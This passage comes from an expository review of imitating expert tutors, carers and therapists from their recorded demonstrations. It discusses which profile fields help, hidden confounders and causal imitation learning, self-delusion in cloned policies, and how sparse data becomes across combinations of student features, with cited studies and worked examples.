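| | Tutor saw the panel | Tutor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Score on explaining new cases | 86% | 63% |
| False beliefs in those explanations | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Follow-up questions to the tutor (without one extreme case per group) | 3.1 | 4.9 |

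These are large differences for four ratings on a three-point scale. But the tutors had never tutored before, and experienced tutors might notice the same things without a panel. The researchers also told the informed tutors to keep the ratings in mind, so part of the benefit could have come from the reminder to think about the student. An earlier experiment by the same group makes it less likely that the reminder explains the whole benefit. Laypeople learned less and asked more questions when the expert overestimated or underestimated their knowledge than when the expert had accurate information. This result also suggests that an outdated profile could harm learning.

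Knowing what a student wrongly believes seems to be less useful to human tutors than knowing what she has yet to learn. *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compared two ways of responding to errors. According to *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992), the tutor either identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, or ignored the type and explained the correct procedure again. Both methods worked equally well, and better than no help. VanLehn adds that tutors who receive a detailed diagnosis of a student's misconceptions typically go on teaching as before.

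Sleeman and colleagues limited their conclusion to procedures that students learn as rules, where a clear explanation of the right method may correct most errors whatever their cause. But even in arithmetic, a computer may be able to use a diagnosis better than people do. Nicolson gave a class of nine-year-olds two half-hour sessions of subtraction practice with one of two versions of a program. When a child made a mistake, one version briefly explained the likely cause, such as forgetting to adjust a column after borrowing from it. The other told the child to try again, and explained the correct method after three errors.

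Test scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with the diagnostic version and 0.30 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of systematic errors fell significantly more with the diagnostic version. Most of the improvement came from a few children who had started out badly, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a record of misconceptions in the profile could help students, but a clone would learn little from it because the tutors in the demonstrations rarely act on it.

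Getting to know a student also helped tutors less than one might expect. In *Investigating microadaptation in one-to-one human tutoring*, Siler and VanLehn (2015) divided physics tutoring sessions into four segments. Some tutors kept the same student throughout, while others met a new one in each segment. Half the pairs worked face to face and half by computer.

Overall, students learned no more from a tutor who already knew them, though they did better on concepts that first came up in the last segment. Keeping the same student helped tutors judge her competence accurately only when they worked by computer, perhaps because a live conversation demands more attention. Siler and VanLehn found no sign that tutors adapted their teaching to these judgments. Tutors with more experience or better knowledge of physics were no more likely than others to adjust the difficulty of their questions. However,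 the tutors knew their students for only one session, and a teacher who has taught a child for a year may know important things about her that no single session would reveal.

### The last few minutes

Tutors can often tell within a few minutes how much support a student needs, which can make a profile field redundant. Suppose a student is equally likely to be advanced or a beginner, and that advanced students answer 90% of questions correctly while beginners answer 40%. After three correct answers in a row, the odds that the student is advanced are $(0.9/0.4)^3 \approx 11.4$ to 1, a probability of about 92%. A tutor who sees those answers learns little more from reading "advanced" in the student's profile. A longer record of the lesson therefore reduces the mutual information between action and profile in the previous section's formula.

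Tutoring sessions support this. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, analyzed about 125 hours in which two experienced tutors helped 42 university students with physics problems. The tutors tended to repeat the same explanation of a principle. If students had not made an error or got stuck, they seldom learned the principle, whatever explanation the tutor gave. After students made an error or got stuck, explanations sometimes helped, and the kind that helped depended on the principle. A good explanation therefore had to come at the right moment, which a clone can recognize only from what the student has just done.

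Tutors can treat stronger and weaker students differently even without a profile. In *Learner characteristics and dialogue*, Mitchell, Ha and colleagues recorded 36 introductory lessons in Java programming, which four tutors taught by typed chat. The tutors could watch the students program but did not see their scores on an initial test or their responses to a survey about their confidence. The researchers later used those scores and responses to divide the students into a stronger and a weaker group. Tutors had given the weaker group more hints and answers and asked them fewer questions. Weaker students also asked more questions, which accounts for at least some of the extra answers.

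It is less clear whether this helped. Weaker students who more often made progress by following a direct instruction from the tutor learned less. Telling them what to do may have let them avoid thinking, but tutors may also give more instructions to students who are already struggling. The statistics are fragile too, because the model for the weaker group used eight predictors chosen from more than 50 candidates, with data on only 21 students.

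Comparisons with computer tutors provide indirect evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* summarizes a 2011 review by VanLehn in which human tutors raised results by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. Programs that responded to each step of a student's work raised them by 0.76, and programs that responded only to final answers by 0.31. Besides the steps of a student's solution, a human tutor can observe things such as her age, her accent and how tired she looks. If responding to those things contributed much to the benefit of tutoring, human tutors should outperform step-based programs by more.

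A profile still helps at the start of a lesson and with facts that the student's work won't reveal. But giving the AI a detailed profile and only the student's latest message probably leaves out more of what the teacher was responding to than giving it the whole lesson and no profile.

### Is it the patient or the practitioner?

Recordings from therapy and medicine usually come from many practitioners, each with their own habits. Health researchers call differences in treatment between doctors or regions "practice variation." A 1973 study by John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn found that rates of tonsil removal differed more than tenfold between areas of Vermont, a gap that differences in the children's throats can hardly explain.

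Let $E$ be the identity of the practitioner. What the patient's profile and the practitioner together reveal about the choice of treatment splits into two parts:

$$I(A;U,E \mid S) = I(A;U \mid S) + I(A;E \mid S,U)$$

The first part is what the profile alone reveals, and the second is what the practitioner's identity adds once the profile is known. Practitioners' habits can affect the first part, so it may not reflect tailoring alone.

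Suppose one therapist suggests exposure exercises, in which clients gradually face what they fear, in 80% of sessions, and another does so in 20%. Neither pays any attention to age. But 80% of the first therapist's clients are young and 80% of the second's are old, and both see equally many people. A clone that receives the client's age but not the therapist's identity will suggest the exercises to young clients with probability

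$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

and to old clients with probability 0.32. Age appears to provide about 0.10 bits of information per decision, although nobody tailored anything to it.

The developer can avoid this by giving the model the therapist's identity during training, then averaging its predictions over both therapists when it helps a client. In the example, the clone would suggest exposure exercises half the time to clients of any age. This works only if each therapist saw both young and old clients. If one saw only young clients and the other only old ones, no amount of data from these two could separate the effect of a client's age from the effect of the therapist's habits.

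Even when practitioners do respond to the patient, the patient may not benefit from it. Project MATCH, an American trial of the 1990s, randomly assigned more than 1,700 people with alcohol problems to one of three talking therapies. The researchers had predicted which kinds of patient would do best in which therapy. Patients improved in all three, and few of the predicted matches made a difference. More recent trials comparing personalized with standard psychotherapy have tended to find a small average advantage for the personalized kind.

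Profiles can be useful in medicine even when the averages are small. A penicillin allergy makes a common antibiotic dangerous, and a therapist who speaks only English can do little for a client who speaks only Polish. In these cases the best help depends on the feature, and competent practitioners almost always act on it. But a clone may miss such cases if they are rare in the demonstrations.

### Tutors who do more

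VanLehn's conclusions are about what tutors commonly do, and some tutors do much more. In studies from the late 1970s, Allan Collins and Albert Stevens recorded tutors asking students what causes heavy rainfall in different parts of the world. When an answer revealed a misunderstanding, the tutor started a conversation designed to correct it. Some tutors also used Socratic methods, leading a student to see that her answer had an absurd consequence.

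How tutors tailor help may depend as much on the task as on the tutor. VanLehn describes a 2015 study in which tutors helped with an invention task and often used more sophisticated methods than tutors typically do. A student inventing something can go wrong in ways that a prepared sequence of exercises doesn't anticipate, so the tutor probably has to find out what she is thinking. Recordings of homework help may therefore show less adaptation than the same tutors are capable of.

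du Boulay (2016) looks back on an earlier effort to describe the rich repertoire of expert teachers working one to one. Critics in the 1980s had complained that the teaching tactics of computer tutors were poor by comparison. That complaint is compatible with VanLehn's review if experts have a large repertoire but seldom need most of it.

Training can also increase what teachers know about their pupils. In *Using Knowledge of Children's Mathematics Thinking in Classroom Teaching*, Carpenter, Fennema and colleagues (1989) randomly assigned 20 first-grade teachers to a month-long workshop on how children learn to solve addition and subtraction problems. These teachers afterwards knew more than untrained teachers about how individual pupils solved problems, and their pupils became better problem solvers. The workshop also changed their teaching in other ways, so we can't credit all of the improvement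 to tailoring.

Other training has had mixed effects. Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues found in *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes* that training made tutors more interactive but less accurate in judging what students understood. Experience does not guarantee better tutoring either. In 2016, the same researchers reported that interaction helped students learn but that expert tutors interacted less than novices. This conflicts with studies in VanLehn's review, in which experts let students do more of the work while novices explained more.

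A developer who wants a clone to adapt to misconceptions should therefore find tutors who do this and record them on tasks that call for it. Adding their lessons to a large collection won't be enough, because the clone would investigate mistakes only as often as the tutors in that collection do on average.

### Which fields are worth recording

For the English tutor, the evidence favors some profile fields over others. Where nobody has tested a field directly, the table gives a judgment from how tutors work:

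| Field | Do tutors act on it? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Level, and which skills are missing | Yes, mainly through pace and amount of support | Yes, with the best evidence |
| Goal, such as an interview in June | Probably, since it determines what to practice | Very likely |
| First language | Probably, when explaining typical errors | Plausible, but the errors soon show in her writing |
| Specific misconceptions | Rarely | Possibly, if the tutor can use them |
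| Anxiety | Often, through praise and tact | Unclear for learning |
| Learning style | Some do | Little good evidence |

Goals deserve more attention than tutoring research gives them. VanLehn notes that students often arrive with homework, so someone else has already chosen the tasks. But when an adult is learning English for a job interview, her tutor has to choose the tasks, and the tutor can't tell from her grammar that she needs to practice describing her last job.

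Developers can check how long each profile field stays useful by training the clone with and without it, then comparing the two versions' predictions for the first, fifth and twentieth messages of lessons kept out of training. If reading level improves predictions only for the first few messages, a short placement exercise could replace it, and the system would store one less fact about the student.

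## What the expert saw and the profile leaves out

Comparing predictions shows which recorded fields a clone needs, but it can't show what the records lack. Suppose carers in a residential home help clients dress. If a client is tired, the carer buttons her cardigan for her. Otherwise the carer prompts her to do it herself, so that she keeps up the skill. Carers can see who is tired, and they always choose correctly. The records give each client's age but not whether she is tired, so tiredness is a hidden cue. On a typical morning, 70% of older clients and 20% of younger clients are tired.

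A clone that receives only age learns to do the task for 70% of older clients and 20% of younger ones, the same rates as the carers. But age doesn't identify which clients in each group are tired, so the clone chooses whom to help at random. If a share $p$ of a group is tired, the clone does the task for a rested client in a fraction $p(1-p)$ of cases and prompts a tired one in another $p(1-p)$. Its error rate is $2p(1-p)$, or 42% for older clients and 32% for younger ones.

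A developer can reduce the errors by making the clone always choose the commoner action for each age group:

| Who decides | Wrong for older clients | Wrong for younger clients | Tired younger clients left without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone given age | 42% | 32% | 80% |
| Commoner action for each age group | 30% | 20% | 100% |

The error rate is lower, but now none of the tired younger clients get help. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake is, which the cloning loss does not measure. If leaving a tired client to struggle is more than four times as bad as helping someone who could have managed, a rule based on age alone should have the AI do the task for every younger client too.

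None of this is visible in the demonstrations. The clone already has the lowest loss possible for its inputs, so more recordings wouldn't lower it. The loss would be the same if the carers had tossed a weighted coin for each client. An inspector who compared rates of help by age would also find that the clone and the carers agreed perfectly.

### When copying preserves the results

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a clone can do as well as an expert who sees more than it does. In their example, drones film highway traffic. The film shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. In a simplified version, the traffic $Z$, the tail light $L$ and the driver's action $A$ are each 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if $Z$ and $L$ are equal, and 0 if they differ.

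The driver sees both the traffic and the light, is always right, and scores 1. The light is on half the time whatever the traffic, so a clone that sees only $Z$ learns to choose each action half the time and scores 0.5. No other rule based on $Z$ would do better. This case is extreme because the traffic doesn't help predict the light. In the carers' example, age helps predict tiredness, so the clone is right for 58% of older clients and 68% of younger ones.

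The theory starts from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Zhang and colleagues call a result $Y$ imitable if the developer can work out, from the recorded data alone, a policy $\pi$ for which

$$P(Y \mid do(\pi)) = P(Y)$$

in every possible world that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of results when the policy makes the decisions, and the right side is the distribution when the expert does. The records don't have to contain $Y$, which is fortunate, since records of tutoring or care often don't show how much the help achieved.

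Whether a result is imitable depends on a version of the backdoor condition, a standard test in causal inference. It requires a set $C$ of fields, all available to the policy, such that

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid C)_{\mathcal{G}_{\underline{A}}}$$

$\mathcal{G}_{\underline{A}}$ is the diagram without the arrows that lead out of the action, so the action no longer affects the result. Any remaining association between the two must come from causes they share. The condition holds if knowing $C$ removes that association. A clone that predicts the expert's action from $C$ then gets the expert's results. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any policy will match those results. The condition fails in the highway example because the tail light affects both the driver's action and its result, and nothing in the film accounts for it.

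### Which fields a profile needs

For a carer or tutor, the condition means that the profile and the recorded situation must together account for everything that influenced the expert's choice and also affects the person in some other way. They don't have to include everything the expert noticed:

| Hidden fact | Influences the carer's choice? | Affects the client in other ways? | Does the clone need it? |
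|---|---|---|---|
| The client is tired | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A supervisor is visiting, so carers prompt more | Yes | No | No |
| The client has poor eyesight, which carers haven't noticed | No | Yes | No |

A clone with no information about the supervisor will prompt on different days from the carers, but the spread of results across clients will be the same. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on training robots from better-informed teachers, uses a stricter test, under which copying loses nothing if the teacher's extra observations are irrelevant to its action once the student's observations are known. The supervisor's visit fails that test, but leaving it out of the profile does no harm. Recording the client's eyesight might allow better help than the carers give, but the clone can match the carers without it.

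Other profile fields can sometimes replace a missing cue. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a self-driving car that has no microphone. The car can copy her perfectly if its cameras show all the surrounding vehicles, because the horns only give her information about those vehicles. Without the side camera, its score falls from 1 to 0.5. In the residential home, a night nurse may tell the carer who slept badly. The clone doesn't need the remark if its profile includes the nurse's sleep chart.

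A series of decisions complicates imitation, because the expert may have chosen them to fit together. Suppose a carer notices in the morning that a client is in low spirits and plans a quiet morning and a lively afternoon. A clone may get the afternoon right from the written schedule but wrongly guess a lively morning, giving the client two lively sessions in a row. Kumor and colleagues give an example in which a clone copies the second decision perfectly but still scores 0.5, because it had to guess the first. They also show a case where a later decision cancels the effect of an earlier mistake.

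Even when the backdoor condition fails, the data can sometimes make successful imitation possible. If help affects the final result only through something in the records, such as whether the client was dressed in time for breakfast, the developer may be able to choose a policy under which that happens as often as it did with the expert. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a synthetic task with images of digits. The distance between the policy's distribution of results and the expert's was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for plain cloning. But a policy can match the overall distribution while helping the wrong people. A home could have as many clients dressed by breakfast as before, while the tired ones are not dressed in time.

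### Noise that nobody saw

Some hidden influences on the recorded action were invisible to the expert too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate these from the cues that the expert saw. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using what they know about holidays and local events, which the dataset omits. Ticket prices also move with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin. In symbols, the recorded action is

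$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert saw, and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is noise that nobody saw.

A good clone should try to infer the holidays, because the staff had reasons to respond to them. It should ignore the operating costs, which the staff didn't consider in their decisions. Ordinary cloning can't ignore these costs if they also affect the recorded situation, because they then help predict the action. The same could happen to a tutor trained on recordings of phone lessons. If a bad line makes both the student and the teacher pause for longer, the clone may learn to pause longer with slower students.

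The remedy for noise relies on its fading with time. If the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise $k$ steps earlier, then the history up to that earlier point, $h_{t-k}$, can't predict it. Shao and colleagues therefore look for a policy $\pi_h$, based on the full history $h_t$, whose errors are also unpredictable from the older history:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

In a simulation of ticket pricing, this method came closest to the experts. A method that removed the noise but ignored the holidays did moderately well. Ordinary cloning did little better than chance, even with the history as an extra input. When the noise lasted 20 steps, this method lost most of its advantage, because history that old contained little information about the current season.

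The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that the developer knows roughly how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues say these assumptions make the method unsuitable for some uses, especially in healthcare. For a tutor, it might work for the length of a pause, but nobody can add noise to a sentence in the same way.

### What the conversation can reveal

A clone can infer some of what the expert saw from how the person responds, much as human tutors react to a student's last few turns. Suppose 80% of tired clients hesitate after a prompt but only 20% of rested ones do, and a younger client has a 20% chance of being tired. If she hesitates once, that chance rises to 50%, and if she hesitates again at the next prompt, to 80%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites RMA, a robotics system that works the same way. Its student model never receives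 the teacher's private information but learns to reconstruct it from its own history.

Language models can learn something similar. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with changing beliefs, goals and moods. An assistant called the Oracle could read this hidden state and used it to write replies. The researchers then trained other models to copy those replies from the conversation alone. Training on the whole dataset raised scores for following users' preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points. Two of the three models also improved at reasoning about people's beliefs and actions, while the third had mixed results. The dataset also included practice questions about users, so the gains can't be attributed to the replies alone, and real people may reveal less than simulated ones.

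If the conversation never reveals the hidden state, copying an informed expert can teach a model to imply knowledge it doesn't have. A carer who knows that a client slept badly may say, "You must be worn out after last night." A model trained to imitate the carer without that knowledge can learn to make such remarks as often as the carer does on average, but to clients who slept well.

A more serious problem is that the clone's own actions become part of the history. In the recordings, carers did tasks only for tired clients, so a carer buttoning a client's cardigan was evidence that the client was tired. If the clone buttons a rested client's cardigan by chance, its history looks like a recording of a tired client, so it will also tie her shoes and cut up her breakfast.

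Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their example, an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize always opens that box, while the other contains a frog. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The mistake is easiest to see in Bayes' rule. After an action $a$ and a response $o$ from the client,

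$$P(\text{tired} \mid a, o) \propto P(\text{tired})\,P(a \mid \text{tired})\,P(o \mid \text{tired}, a)$$

The middle factor is valid evidence when a carer who could see the client chose the action, but it should be left out when the clone chose the action without knowing whether the client was tired. Carers never did the task for rested clients, so including the factor makes the chance that she is rested zero, and her protests can't raise it again.

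*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports the same behavior in a game with five options, one of them correct. In some versions, the clone picked an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 rounds, despite feedback that it was wrong. Clones succeeded under a wider range of conditions when the experts made more mistakes, because the recordings then looked more like the clones' own play. In simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed, giving the clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse.

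The same history did no such harm to DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert what she would have done in each resulting situation. In the residential home, a carer could watch the clone work and record what she would do next, including after its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that learners trained this way can eventually match the expert if the history reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. Cloning from fixed recordings lacks this guarantee. But a carer's time is expensive, and in therapy even a recoverable mistake may be unacceptable.

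### Who sees which expert

Clients go to experts who are nearby, speak their language and charge what they can afford, so they aren't matched with experts at random. In the previous section's example, age stood in for one therapist's habits. A feature can also stand in for a whole school of practice. Suppose most Polish speakers in a dataset attended one clinic, where every therapist was trained to explore clients' childhoods. The clone will learn to ask Polish speakers about their childhoods, even though no therapist there considered being Polish a reason to ask.

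The earlier remedy of averaging the model's predictions over therapists works if clients reached their therapists by chance, but it can do harm if someone matched them deliberately. Suppose a family doctor sends people with severe phobias to a therapist who uses exposure exercises in 80% of sessions, and people with mild ones to a therapist who uses them in 20%. Neither therapist adjusts for severity, because the doctor has already done so. The averaged clone suggests exposure half the time to everyone, so the doctor's matching of treatment to severity is lost.

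Severity influences the treatment through the choice of therapist, and it also affects the client directly. To meet the backdoor condition, the profile therefore has to include what the doctor knew. The therapist's name isn't enough, because a new client of the clone doesn't have a therapist.

A recorded diagnosis depends on access to an assessment as well as on having the condition. Suppose 10% of students in each of two schools have dyslexia, and the first school identifies 80% of them while the second identifies only 20%. Among students with no diagnosis, about 2% have dyslexia in the first school and 8% in the second, so an empty diagnosis field is weaker evidence that a student doesn't have dyslexia in the second school.

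A profile may show no dyslexia diagnosis because the student was never assessed. Teachers can compensate by watching how the student reads, but an AI that imitates them from profiles lacks that information. If it is trained at a school that assesses nearly every student, it learns that students without a diagnosis almost never need help with reading. If a school that assesses few students then adopts it, most students with dyslexia there won't get that help. Adding a "never assessed" field to the profile would help, and so would a short reading test, which measures the need directly.

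### Would richer records solve the problem?

One possible remedy is to record more. If the home had noted who was tired, the clone would have made no mistakes. Video might be better, since it could capture cues that carers can't put into words. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion does less damage when the observations contain the hidden fact. But more fields leave fewer examples for each combination of features, and an extra field can make a clone worse even with unlimited data.

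Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knew which way it was facing. The clone had only a compass, which the wind disturbed. During training, the compass reading helped to predict the expert's turns. When the wind changed, the clone steered into walls:

| | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
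| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| Clone without the compass | 77.9% | 39.8% |
| Clone with the compass | 0% | 0% |

Three other methods that used the compass also failed every time in these mazes. In training conditions, they had done about as well as versions without the compass, and sometimes better. A developer who judges a profile field by how well it predicts held-out lessons could therefore keep a harmful one. The researchers designed the wind to cause trouble, so the complete failure is a worst case. They also knew the causal diagram, so they knew to leave out the compass.

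In a care home, the equivalent might be a record of who pressed the call bell. Where staff come quickly, tired clients press it, and the clone learns to treat a press as a sign of tiredness. In an understaffed home, tired clients may have stopped pressing it, and the clone will then treat them as energetic. Testing the clone in a second home before release would be more informative than testing it on held-out records from the first.

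New records also can't add information missing from old demonstrations. Suppose the home buys a sensor that detects tiredness, but its recordings of carers don't show who was tired. The recordings show only that carers did the task for 70% of older clients. Carers who help only tired clients would produce this result if 70% of clients were tired, and so would carers who help only rested clients if 70% were rested. A developer who is wrong about the mix of clients could train the clone to do the opposite of what the carers did. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such reversals are possible when the hidden feature determines which action is right but doesn't affect how the situation develops. In their simulated recommender system, imitation worked perfectly when the users matched those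 in the expert data but failed badly when the mix was reversed, even though the model still appeared to succeed by its own training measure.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also simulated a robot that feeds, dresses and bathes disabled people. The expert data left out each patient's build, impairment and preferences, but the robot also received a reward for completing the task. The incomplete data generally helped it learn, even with a different mix of patients, so a modest amount of outcome data may make flawed demonstrations usable.

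The expert's own reason for acting is probably the easiest useful information to record. After buttoning a person's cardigan, a carer can tap "tired" on a screen to add the reason that the profile leaves out, at least when she knows why she acted. She should also record tiredness when she only prompts the person to do the buttons, or the developer will see the cue only in cases where she acted on it.

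Another approach is to limit what the expert can see. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) does this with simulated teachers, hiding their private information so that they learn behavior the student can copy. Human tutors could teach by typed chat, seeing only the profile that the model will receive. They may teach less well that way, but they will also demonstrate how to ask for missing information. A carer who can see that a client is tired doesn't ask how the client feels, so a model that imitates her doesn't learn to ask either. If she were advising by text message, she would have to ask.

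## How quickly examples run out across combinations of features

Every field that a developer adds to a profile divides the demonstrations into smaller groups. Suppose an English tutor's profile has four age bands, three levels, ten first languages, six diagnoses (counting "none" as one) and five goals. That makes

$$4 \times 3 \times 10 \times 6 \times 5 = 3{,}600$$

combinations. Each combination is a cell, such as "over 60, beginner, Polish speaker, dyslexia, preparing for an interview". Coverage is the number of people in the demonstrations who fall in each cell. With 10,000 students, it averages 2.8. Even if every cell is equally likely, chance leaves about $3{,}600 \times e^{-2.78} \approx 220$ cells empty, and nearly a quarter of cells have at most one student.

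Real populations are spread much less evenly across combinations of features. Suppose 10% of students are over 60, 20% are beginners, 5% speak Polish, 5% have dyslexia and 10% are preparing for an interview. If these features are unrelated, a developer would need 200,000 students to expect one with all five. Adding one more yes/no field to the profile would double the number of possible combinations.

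Students with rare combinations of features barely affect the average loss, but they are often the ones who most need different help from other students.

### People, not turns

A large collection of conversations can still cover very few people. In *The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus*, Caines, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2020) released transcripts of 102 English lessons, each about an hour of typed chat with an experienced teacher. *The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus version 2* (2022), by the same group, expanded the collection to 260 lessons and 41,484 turns, but only 13 students and two teachers took part. The students had seven first languages, so at least one language has a single speaker, and a model can't separate what is typical of that language from what is typical of that person.

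The new lessons did not fill the gaps either. All 158 were at B2 or C2, the fourth and sixth of the six CEFR levels. There were still only 36 lessons at B1, 29 at C1, and none below B1.

Repeated lessons with the same student add less information than lessons with new students. A standard formula for the effective number of lessons is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of lessons, $m$ is the number per student, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the teachers' help that lies between students rather than between lessons with the same student. With 260 lessons, 20 per student and $\rho = 0.5$, the collection is worth about 25 lessons with 25 different students. Yang and colleagues trained their level-conditioned tutor on these lessons. Thirteen students over four levels is about three per level, so a tutor that imitates these lessons learns how two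 teachers treated a handful of people.

In robotics, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much variety in demonstrations matters. It used over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, collected in up to 32 places, and tested the clones in new places. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), citing this work, reports that going from one training place to sixteen raised the score for pouring water from 0.14 to 0.74 out of 1. More demonstrations in the same places stopped helping at about 50 per combination of place and object.

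A tutor has a harder task than these robots because it has to learn how help should change from one student to another, which takes many kinds of people and several of each kind. A robot should pour water in much the same way in every kitchen, so it mainly learns from variety what to ignore. The robot results are a good reason to count people instead of turns, but they aren't evidence that 32 people would be enough.

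*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) presents a system that generates a small adapter for a language model from a user's profile. Training on more varied users improved its results, but training on a larger number of users did not improve them significantly.

### Adding up separate effects

A model can predict what experts would do in an empty cell only by assuming that it resembles the filled ones in some way. An additive model assumes that each feature has its own effect, whatever the other features are:

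$$\text{score} = b + \alpha_{\text{age}} + \beta_{\text{level}} + \gamma_{\text{language}} + \delta_{\text{diagnosis}} + \eta_{\text{goal}}$$

A higher score might mean that a hint is more likely. One value of each feature serves as a baseline, so the model needs only 24 numbers to cover all 3,600 cells, and 10,000 students are plenty to estimate them. The model can make a prediction for a 63-year-old Polish beginner with dyslexia even if the data include no such student, because they include many people over 60, many beginners and so on.

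The assumption fails when features interact. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example with 101 people in four groups, where the model has to answer yes or no for each person:

| Group | People | Right answer | Errors without group features | Errors of additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
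| Older women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

Without group features, the best model predicts "no" for everyone. The additive model makes half as many errors, but all of them are for young women, for whom the first model was always right.

More data would not help. Let older men have the score $b$, and let being young add $y$ and being a woman add $f$. To get the other three groups right, the model needs $b < 0$, $b + y > 0$ and $b + f > 0$. The score for young women is then

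$$b + y + f = (b + y) + (b + f) - b > 0$$

so the model must answer "yes" for them.

Adding a separate effect for every pair of features would fix this example. For the tutor's profile, this would raise the count from 24 numbers to 221. Data from 10,000 students could still support that many, though many pairs would be rare. The model would still miss effects that depend on three features at once. A large neural network can represent any of these interactions, but it still has to learn each one from people who have that combination of features.

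### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating each cell separately and ignoring the cells. The estimate for a cell is a weighted average of what experts did in that cell, $\bar{a}_c$, and a broader prediction, $\hat{a}_0$:

$$\hat{a}_c = w\,\bar{a}_c + (1-w)\,\hat{a}_0, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the cell, and $r$ is the variance within cells divided by the variance between them. If experts' choices vary a lot among similar people and the cells differ little, $r$ is large and the cell's own data get little weight. For a choice between hinting and not hinting, $r$ is about 20 if the average hinting rate is 50% and the rates in different cells typically differ from it by about 11 percentage points.

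Suppose teachers hint to half of all students, but hinted to everyone in one cell:

| People in the cell | Weight on the cell's own data | Estimated hinting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 180 | 0.90 | 95% |

With three people, the estimate barely moves, which is sensible because three hints in a row are quite likely by chance. The broader prediction could come from the additive model instead of the overall average, so that the cell's own data only have to correct for interactions.

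Pooling reduces the average error across cells but increases the error for small cells that really are unusual. This can be dangerous when a feature rules out an option. Suppose doctors give penicillin to 40% of patients with some infection, and a cell contains three allergic patients, none of whom received it. A system that pools towards the overall rate would give the fourth allergic patient penicillin 35% of the time. Developers should program such rules directly. The right value of $r$ is also uncertain for rare cells, where it matters most, because developers can estimate it well only from cells with many people, and rare cells may differ from the average by more.

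Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, use a similar idea to predict how individuals will answer survey questions. They train one adapter on everybody's answers, then learn a small correction for each person. The correction starts at zero, so someone with no recorded answers gets the shared model. In one configuration, the correction has 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, compared with 524,288 for a separate adapter. Its smaller size makes it less likely to overfit the 20 to 40 answers a person typically gives. This method predicted answers at least as well as separate adapters did. A tutor could have a correction for each cell instead of each person, though a cell with no students would still get only the shared model.

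### Borrowing from similar people

A model can also look up the most similar demonstrations each time it acts. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots. Its policy finds the recorded situations closest to the current one. For each, it predicts an action from the recorded situation, what the expert did there and how the current situation differs. It then combines the predictions, usually by averaging. In a real furniture-assembly task, it succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 44% for ordinary cloning. Copying the expert's action in the nearest situation usually worked much worse than cloning, so the model has to learn how to adjust for the differences.

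The method depends on a good measure of similarity. When Pfeifer and colleagues replaced the nearest situations with random ones, performance was poor. A robot can measure the distance between two positions of its arm, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two students. A 63-year-old beginner may need the same help as a 25-year-old beginner, or her needs may be closer to those of an advanced student her own age. One reasonable approach is to give more weight to the fields that tutors act on and that improve learning, such as level. Even then, averaging over neighbors assumes that similar people need similar help, and the penicillin example violates that assumption too.

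Adding more users to the training data helps some methods more than others. *APM* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their style to users, compared training sets of 500 to 4,000 users. A trained classifier benefited significantly from more users. Retrieval-based methods were limited mainly by the language model's ability to infer a style from the retrieved examples.

### What pretraining adds

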